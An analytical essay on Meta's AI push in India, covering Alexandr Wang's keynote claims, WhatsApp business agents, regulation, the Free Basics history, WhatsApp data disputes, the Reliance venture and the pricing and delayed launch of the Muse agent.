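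Setting up a simple agent in ten minutes is believable. A tailor could enter her opening hours, prices and delivery area in that time, and the language model can already hold a conversation. She would need longer to prepare the agent for difficult questions, such as whether she can alter a wedding blouse by Friday or will refund a customer who gave her the wrong measurements. Unless she tells the agent to pass such questions to her, it may promise something she can't deliver.

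How much she gains depends on how many messages the agent can handle and how serious its mistakes are. If she gets 60 messages a day and spends two minutes on each, an agent that answers 45 of them correctly saves her an hour and a half a day. But if it also quotes one customer 500 rupees for work that costs 1,500, she may lose the day's profit or the customer. A shop that mostly gets questions about opening hours can use the agent more safely than one that negotiates every order.

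Carter and Hermansen say the basic versions of the AI tools in Meta apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram are generally free, with charges for more advanced features. Even a free agent may be worth a lot to Meta, because it gives shops and their customers another reason to do business on WhatsApp.

Wang also said that companies use Meta's generative AI to make ads and reach customers "way more efficiently", but he gave no figure. AI could improve efficiency by making ads cheaper to produce or by making them sell more. Carter and Hermansen provide some evidence that it lowers production costs. They describe Farheen Ahmad, a content creator with more than 110,000 followers who earns most of her money from promoting brands. With AI, she can write, film and publish in hours instead of days, and she now earns more than she did as head of a startup.

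Her success is weaker evidence for Meta's tools in particular, because she writes scripts with ChatGPT and Claude, edits with Meta's Edits app, and generates extra pictures and video with Meta AI and two other companies' products. She is also unusually skilled, since she teaches other people how to use AI. A bakery owner who makes one ad a month with these tools might save a designer's fee but wouldn't get a new career.

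The bakery could test whether AI-made ads sell more by showing its old ad to a random half of its audience and the new one to the other half. If it spent 5,000 rupees on each ad, and the old one brought in 50 orders and the new one 60, each order would cost 100 rupees with the old ad and about 83 with the new one. The bakery would then have to repeat the test, because a difference of ten orders could easily be luck. It would also need to know how many people would have ordered without seeing either ad.

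### Are any of these personal superintelligence?

Wang said the uses he had described gave Meta "confidence about what we're building towards", and he moved on to personal superintelligence less than a minute later. But most of those uses don't resemble an AI that knows one person and works towards that person's goals.

| Example | What Meta contributed | Whom it works for | What it has to know about that person |
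|---|---|---|---|
| Onco-Seg | SAM 3 | Radiologists and radiotherapy teams | Nothing, only the patient's scan |
| I-Stem | A grant, and WhatsApp as a channel | People with disabilities | For career guidance, their disability, skills and interests |
| AgriPoint | SAM 3 or a related model, according to Wang | Farmers | Nothing, only a picture of the leaves |
| WhatsApp business agent | The whole product | The business | Its prices, stock and policies |
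| Advertising tools | The whole product | The advertiser | Its product and customers |

Onco-Seg and AgriPoint support a different claim, that outsiders can turn Meta's open models into useful tools for jobs Meta never planned for. Carter and Hermansen describe a better example that Wang left out. Adalat AI, an Indian organisation, adapted Meta's Llama to Indian pronunciation and legal terms, and its software transcribes proceedings and summarises documents in about 4,000 courtrooms, or roughly a fifth of India's courts. Its co-founder says cross-examinations that used to take days can now take hours. This court software isn't a personal AI either, but it is used much more widely than anyone has documented for Onco-Seg, I-Stem or AgriPoint.

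I-Stem comes closest to Wang's vision. It works towards a blind student's goals by helping her read her textbook, fill in a form and choose a career, and it would do this better if it remembered which subjects she liked. It can do this without superintelligence, but it needs accurate document conversion, speech recognition that works in her language and websites that the software can access.

The WhatsApp agent, by contrast, works for the tailor, while the customer wants the lowest price for her blouse. If she someday uses her own Muse agent to negotiate, Meta would be running the AI for both sides and would have to show that neither agent gives the other confidential information, such as the highest price the customer is willing to pay.

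Wang could fairly answer that a personal AI would use specialised tools instead of replacing them. A farmer's agent might send a photograph of her potatoes to a program that recognises blight, find in its records that the same field had blight last year, compare the prices of two treatments and order the cheaper one. Each step looks possible with current technology. But the agent would depend on the program's diagnosis, and even detailed information about the farmer wouldn't help it detect that the program had misclassified mud as blight.

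## What did Meta want from India, and what has India received?

More than half a billion Indians use at least one of Meta's apps every day, according to Wang. That is about one in seven of the company's daily users and roughly a third of India's population. In New Delhi he asked governments for policies that would help companies like his. Meta has since released several AI products in India, but not the Muse agent, which comes closest to the personal superintelligence he described.

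### "One of the most important countries"

The Mainstream's *Meta highlights India as key market to accelerate personal superintelligence vision* (2026) quotes Wang as calling India "one of the most important countries for Meta, full stop", and one of the few where the company could "scale personal superintelligence very fast". These are his strongest comments about India, but they aren't in either transcript of the keynote. The article says only that he was speaking at the summit, and it mixes these lines with others that do come from the keynote.

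He probably made the remark about Meta in another session or an interview. In the same quotation, he says India has more consumer AI companies than the United States, a claim he also made to Rishi Sunak the day before the keynote. But the news agency ANI's account of that conversation, published by Asianet Newsable (2026), doesn't include the Meta remark.

Meta's own record supports him, wherever he said it. In TelecomTalk's *Meta India Head Highlights India as Playbook for Global Strategy*, Sandhya Devanathan, who runs Meta's Indian business, calls India Meta AI's biggest market by usage and a "playbook" for launches elsewhere. India was one of the first countries to get Instagram Reels, in 2020, and the first to get payments on WhatsApp Business. An agent inside WhatsApp could spread just as quickly. If 5% of Meta's daily users in India tried it, that would be 25 million people, 2.5 times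 the number who set up Muse in the United States and Canada in its first month and a half.

Indian users bring in much less money, though. In the fourth quarter of 2023, the last for which Meta published these figures, its average revenue per Facebook user was $68.44 in the United States and Canada and $5.52 in Asia and the Pacific, a region that includes rich countries such as Japan. Meta expects the Indian figure to grow. In Outlook Business' *India a Key Priority Market; Reels, Biz Messaging Supercharging Growth*, Devanathan puts India's "ad penetration" at about 0.5%, presumably of GDP, and says this leaves "big headroom" compared with markets such as the United States.

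### What Wang asked governments for

Besides the four building blocks of AI, Wang asked for bold national strategies and no "patchworks" of rules. India was already doing much of this.

| What Wang asked for | What India had when he spoke | What Meta could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | A large pool of engineers, which he praised | Staff, and developers who build on its models |
| Energy | A law of December 2025 opening nuclear power to private companies | Electricity for data centres |
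| Data | AIKosh, and a privacy law that exempts what people publish about themselves | Material for training |
| Computing power | About 38,000 subsidised graphics processors for Indian developers | More developers able to run its open models |
| A national strategy | The IndiaAI Mission, approved in March 2024 | A government that buys and promotes AI |
| Consistent rules that encourage innovation | Guidelines that recommend no separate AI law for now | Fewer limits on its products |

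The public computing programme rents out processors for about 65 rupees an hour each. A small team could adapt an open model such as Muse Glimmer using eight of them for 100 hours, which would cost 52,000 rupees, or about $550. That is a real help to a startup, but the programme is small compared with Meta. Zuckerberg had said Meta would have more than 1.3 million such processors by the end of 2025, about 34 times as many as the programme has. The whole IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 103.7 billion rupees over five years, less than 1% of what Meta expected to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone.

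India's AI governance guidelines, which the IT ministry published in November 2025, are close to what Wang wanted. They put responsible innovation ahead of precaution when other things are equal, and rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures. But the government does act on particular harms. Rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, the day after the keynote, require labels on realistic AI-generated media and give platforms three hours, instead of 36, to remove content after an official order.

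The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 is stricter. A company generally needs a person's consent to use their data for a stated purpose, and may collect only what that purpose requires. These requirements are hard to reconcile with an agent that is supposed to understand everything its user cares about. The law also bans targeting ads at people under 18 based on their data. But the rules published in November 2025 gave companies 18 months to comply with most of the law, and the largest penalty is 2.5 billion rupees, about $26 million. The law exempts individuals' use of data for personal purposes, and it isn't clear whether that exemption would cover a company's notes about a user's friends.

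Part of the law is being challenged in the Supreme Court. According to Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026), the court asked for responses in October to a request to suspend the disputed provisions, and set a hearing for 17 November. Roy and Chatterjee's *Ambani, Adani-linked media groups among petitioners challenging data protection law* describes petitioners that are media companies and object to the lack of an exemption for journalism. Their case has little to do with what Meta may do with its users' data.

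### Would India benefit from Wang's policies?

Wang's complaint about inconsistent rules is valid, and it applies more to small companies than to Meta. If five Indian states each required a separate audit of an AI product, at two million rupees an audit, Meta could easily pay the ten million rupees, but a startup with ten employees might have to give up on four of the states. One audit that all five accepted could protect people just as well. His other requests would also help Indian companies, since neither a company nor a university group can train a model without electricity and processors, whatever the law is.

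However, consistent rules can also be strict, and Meta has opposed some that were both. The European Union's AI Act applies across 27 countries, but in July 2025 Meta refused to sign the accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. In the same year, Meta set up political groups in the United States to support candidates who oppose state AI laws. The word "patchwork" usually refers to that fight, but India had no comparable set of state AI laws. In Outlook Business' *India A Priority Market; DPDP Law Brought Clarity For Tech Cos*, Devanathan welcomed the national data protection law.

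India's government also wants things that Meta can't easily give it. Anirudh Suri explained in a Carnegie Endowment discussion that the hosts put "impact" in the summit's name because they cared most about sectors that reach most of the population, such as farming, education and healthcare. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* describes a further ambition to make India a counterweight to the United States and China. A country that runs its schools and clinics on an American company's models gets the benefits sooner but becomes more dependent on that company. Open weights reduce the problem, because Meta can't switch off a model that an Indian hospital has already downloaded, though it could still switch off an agent that runs in its own cloud.

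The interests differ most over data. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed giving AI developers an automatic licence to train on copyrighted works, in return for royalties. Developers would get the access Wang asked for, and copyright holders would be paid but couldn't refuse to have their work used. Wang didn't say in the keynote whether access to data should be free.

### Free Basics

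Meta had offered India free technology before. In February 2015 the company, then called Facebook, partnered with the mobile operator Reliance Communications to launch a service there that let people use a selection of simple websites without paying for mobile data. It was part of the Internet.org project, and Facebook later renamed the service Free Basics.

Fortune (2015) reported that Zuckerberg wanted to connect more than four billion people who had no internet access, about a quarter of them in India. Full-page advertisements for the project filled Indian newspapers. Many Indians objected that it offered poor people a second-class internet, and that dropped calls and slow connections were more urgent problems.

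The deeper objection was that Facebook controlled the technical conditions for joining, so a new Indian messaging service might have to compete with a free Facebook while its own customers paid for every megabyte. Facebook replied that any developer who met the conditions could take part, and that some internet was better than none, which was a strong argument for anyone who couldn't afford data.

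On 8 February 2016 the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India banned operators from charging different prices for data depending on its content. Facebook withdrew Free Basics from India within days.

The ban did not keep Indians offline for long. That September Jio, a new mobile network owned by the billionaire Mukesh Ambani, began offering free calls and data, and prices fell across the industry. Hundreds of millions of people then got the whole internet, and many used it for WhatsApp. Nobody could have relied on this when the regulator made its decision, but it shows that Indians did not have to choose between Facebook's selection and no internet at all.

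A free Muse agent would probably be legal under the 2016 rule, which is about the price of data. But it could raise the same concern about control as Free Basics, which limited the websites people could open without paying. An agent that buys someone's groceries chooses the shop, and Meta plans to earn fees from such purchases. A grocer who doesn't pay might lose customers because their agents never suggest her shop, even if it is still on the open internet.

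### WhatsApp's data

The other dispute was in the news when Wang arrived. In January 2021 WhatsApp told users they had to accept a new privacy policy to keep using the app. Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site, notes that the previous policy, from 2016, had let people opt out of sharing data with Facebook. The dispute was over information such as phone numbers, device details and users' dealings with businesses. The contents of personal messages stayed encrypted.

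In November 2024 the Competition Commission of India fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees and banned WhatsApp from sharing user data for advertising for five years. It reasoned that users had no real choice because the people they needed to talk to were on WhatsApp. A year later an appeals tribunal kept the fine but removed the ban. The fine was about $22 million, less than Meta's hourly revenue, so the ban was the part that could have changed the company's behaviour.

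Both sides then appealed to the Supreme Court, with the regulator challenging the part of the tribunal's ruling that allowed data sharing for advertising (Onmanorama, 2026). On 3 February 2026, 16 days before Wang's speech, the judges told Meta and WhatsApp that they could not "play with the right to privacy of citizens" (The Week, 2026). They worried about "silent customers" who depend on the app and don't understand what they have agreed to. ThePrint's *SC to hear Meta-WhatsApp privacy policy case on Monday* (2026) listed the next hearing for 23 February, four days after the speech.

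Bar and Bench reports that WhatsApp has since told the court it will give users more say over how it shares their data, and that the regulator still wants the five-year ban reinstated. The appeals appear still to be pending. They bear on Wang's argument that people would abandon an AI company that behaved badly, because the regulator had concluded that WhatsApp's users couldn't realistically leave. Muse already runs inside WhatsApp in other countries.

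Meta's relations with the government got no easier after the summit. Hindustan Times' *Centre questions Meta's 'intermediary' status over Facebook, Instagram ads* (2026) reports that in September the government questioned whether Meta counts as an "intermediary" when it runs advertisements. Indian law gives intermediaries some protection from liability for material they store or pass on for others. Meta takes money for advertisements and decides who sees them, so the government has a reasonable point. The government could make the same point more strongly about an agent that recommends a product, orders it and earns a fee.

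WhatsApp is also resisting a rule that would tie each account to a SIM card in the user's phone, and it faces a 31 December deadline, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026). The rule is meant to make fraud harder, including "digital arrest" scams, in which criminals pretend to be police on video calls. WhatsApp is in court over separate rules that would make it identify who first sent a message, and the opposition Congress Party has sued Meta over automated removal of political posts.

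These cases partly support Wang's complaint, since Meta has to deal with several ministries, a competition regulator and the courts. But they are about fraud, privacy and political speech, and a bold AI strategy wouldn't resolve any of them.

### Reliance, cables and data centres

Meta's most important Indian partner is Reliance Industries, Ambani's conglomerate. In 2020 Meta paid $5.7 billion for almost 10% of Jio Platforms, Reliance's digital business. In August 2025 the two companies announced a joint venture to sell Indian businesses AI tools for tasks such as customer service, marketing and finance. Reliance holds 70% and Meta 30%, with an initial investment of 8.55 billion rupees (about $100 million at the time). Meta's share, roughly $30 million, was about 0.2% of the $14.3 billion it had just spent on Scale AI.

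The partners planned to build their products on Llama, whose weights were open. Eight months later, Meta released Muse Spark without open weights. The venture can presumably get Meta's newer models by agreement. Other large Indian companies are in a weaker position. The licence for Muse Spark Open requires them to negotiate with Meta, so an Indian software firm could need permission from a company that part-owns its competitor.

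Meta's partner Reliance also works with Google. In October 2025 it began offering eligible Jio customers 18 months of Google's paid Gemini plan for free, so it was helping a rival win the same users Wang wanted to reach.

Meta is also building Project Waterworth, an undersea cable announced in February 2025 that will run for more than 50,000 kilometres and connect the United States with India, Brazil, South Africa and other countries. Meta's plans for data centres in India are less definite. Indian newspapers have linked it to capacity at a Reliance campus in Chennai and at a site that the Indian company Sify is developing in Visakhapatnam. Google has publicly promised to spend $15 billion on its own hub in Visakhapatnam. Other investors were also active around the summit. Fortune (2026) reported that Neysa, an Indian company that rents out AI computing, had attracted several funds and was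 seeking another $600 million in loans.

Muse gives each user a separate virtual machine in Meta's cloud, so tens of millions of Indian users would need a lot of computing power. Meta could supply it from abroad, but data centres in India would shorten response times and bring some of the investment to the country.

### Waiting for the Muse agent

India was not among the first countries to get Muse, despite what Wang had said about scaling quickly there.

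| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Meta launches Muse in the United States |
| 18 September | Canada follows |
| 8 October | Some Indians see a Muse icon in Instagram but can't install the app |
| By 10 November | Japan and Singapore have Muse, and Indians can join a waiting list |
| By 24 November | The United Kingdom has Muse |
| Early December | No reported launch in India |

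The October episode looks like a mistake. According to *Meta Muse not available in India* (Kapoor, 2026), the icon appeared when people tried to share a Reel, but those who tapped it and then "Get app" saw that the app was "not available in your country".

A month later, Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* reported, citing The Hindu, that Meta's rupee prices had come to light, which suggested a launch might be near, but that Meta had confirmed neither the prices nor a date. The Hindu also found that some Indians had signed up through a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be in another country, and kept their access after switching it off. This breaks Meta's terms, and Meta may suspend the linked account, so a tailor who gets her orders through Instagram would risk her business by trying the assistant this way.

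Two weeks later, Muse was available in the United Kingdom, according to Manga's *Could Meta Muse change How You Use AI?* (2026). Strict regulation is therefore an unlikely explanation for India's wait, since British privacy law is in many ways tougher than India's and is fully in force, while companies didn't yet have to follow most of the Indian law.

Money is a more likely reason. If each user's agent cost Meta $2 a month to run, the $24 a year would be more than the average Facebook user in Asia and the Pacific brought in at the 2023 rate, but far less than the several hundred dollars that Zuckerberg says Meta already earns from an American who uses Muse. Meta may also have wanted to find problems while the service was small. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails* (2026), another Reuters report, describes concerns inside the company at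 launch that Muse mismanaged access to sensitive personal data. Making an agent work with Indian payment systems, shops and languages also takes time.

### What would it cost?

The reported prices are 1,799 rupees a month for the Power plan and 8,999 for Max. Americans pay $20 and $100, or about 1,900 and 9,500 rupees, so Indians would get a discount of roughly 5%, though their incomes are lower by a much larger percentage.

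India's official labour survey found that regular employees earned an average of 21,103 rupees a month in the spring of 2024, and casual workers 433 rupees a day. Wages have risen somewhat since then, but at those rates the cheaper plan would take 8.5% of an average regular employee's monthly pay, or just over four days of a casual worker's pay. Max would take 43% of the regular employee's monthly pay.

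A year of the Power plan costs about 0.3% of GDP per head in the United States and would cost about 9% in India. At India's percentage, an American would pay around $660 a month.

However, these plans are for heavy users. Radochia's tasks fitted easily within his free allowance, so a free Indian account might be enough for most people if its allowance is as generous as the American one. Meta hasn't promised that it will be.

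Indians are also used to much lower prices. WhatsApp Plus, which adds extras such as stickers and ringtones, costs 79 rupees a month, according to Tech2. The Power plan would cost almost 23 times as much. OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees, then offered it free for a year. If the reported prices are right, Meta is aiming its paid plans at well-off professionals and businesses, and would have to reach everyone else with the free version.

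### What Indians can use already

Meta AI, the general assistant, has been available in India since June 2024, and BTW Media reported significant growth there while Meta was still planning Llama 4. Ordinary Indians are most likely to use a Muse model through Meta AI, because it is free and built into WhatsApp and Instagram. Meta put Muse Spark and then Muse Spark 1.1 into the Meta AI app. But Meta often gives new features to Americans first, and it isn't clear from the public record which model answers WhatsApp questions in India.

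The waiting list for Muse may soon matter less. Free Press Journal mentions reports that WhatsApp could replace Meta AI with Muse, and Meta has said that Muse will come to its Ray-Ban glasses in India "in the coming months". If WhatsApp made the switch, Indians would get the agent without a waiting list, in an app they open every day. They would also lose the simpler assistant, whether or not they wanted an AI that acts for them.

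Indian businesses and developers have received more than consumers. WhatsApp launched Meta Business Agent in India in July, and Muse Voice Transcribe supports five Indian languages. Anyone with suitable hardware can download Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open, but Meta offers its strongest models only through its API and Muse Code.

None of these is a general model made for India. Wang didn't promise one, although The Mainstream and several other outlets reported that he had. Indian companies have been building their own. At the summit, Sarvam AI presented two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which it had trained from scratch for Indian languages on processors from the government's programme.

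### The rest of the Global South

By late November Muse was available in five countries, including Singapore. All five were rich, although Wang had spoken of technology designed for "societies across the global south".

Meta AI has reached much further. In 2024 Meta launched it in Nigeria, Ghana, Pakistan, South Africa, Mexico, Indonesia and many other countries, often within months of the American launch. Brazil had to wait until October. In July its data protection authority had stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. It let Meta resume in August, after the company agreed to tell people about the practice and make it easier to object. Regulation got Brazilians better terms and, as Wang might have predicted, delayed the product, but only by a few months.

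Several countries have used Meta's older models to build what Wang said he wanted. Nine days before his speech, Chile's national AI centre and partners across Latin America launched Latam-GPT, a version of Llama adapted by training it on regional material. It could, for example, answer questions about a Peruvian local election better than a model trained mainly on American websites. The centre and its partners could build it without waiting for Meta to decide that the market was worth serving.

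Meta no longer has this role to itself. AI Singapore, a government programme that makes models for South-East Asian languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, had also built on Llama. In November 2025 it released a version based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Muse Spark Open gives such groups a newer Meta model, but the best Chinese open models score higher. A ministry that wants to build a public service will have to compare the licences as well as the test results.
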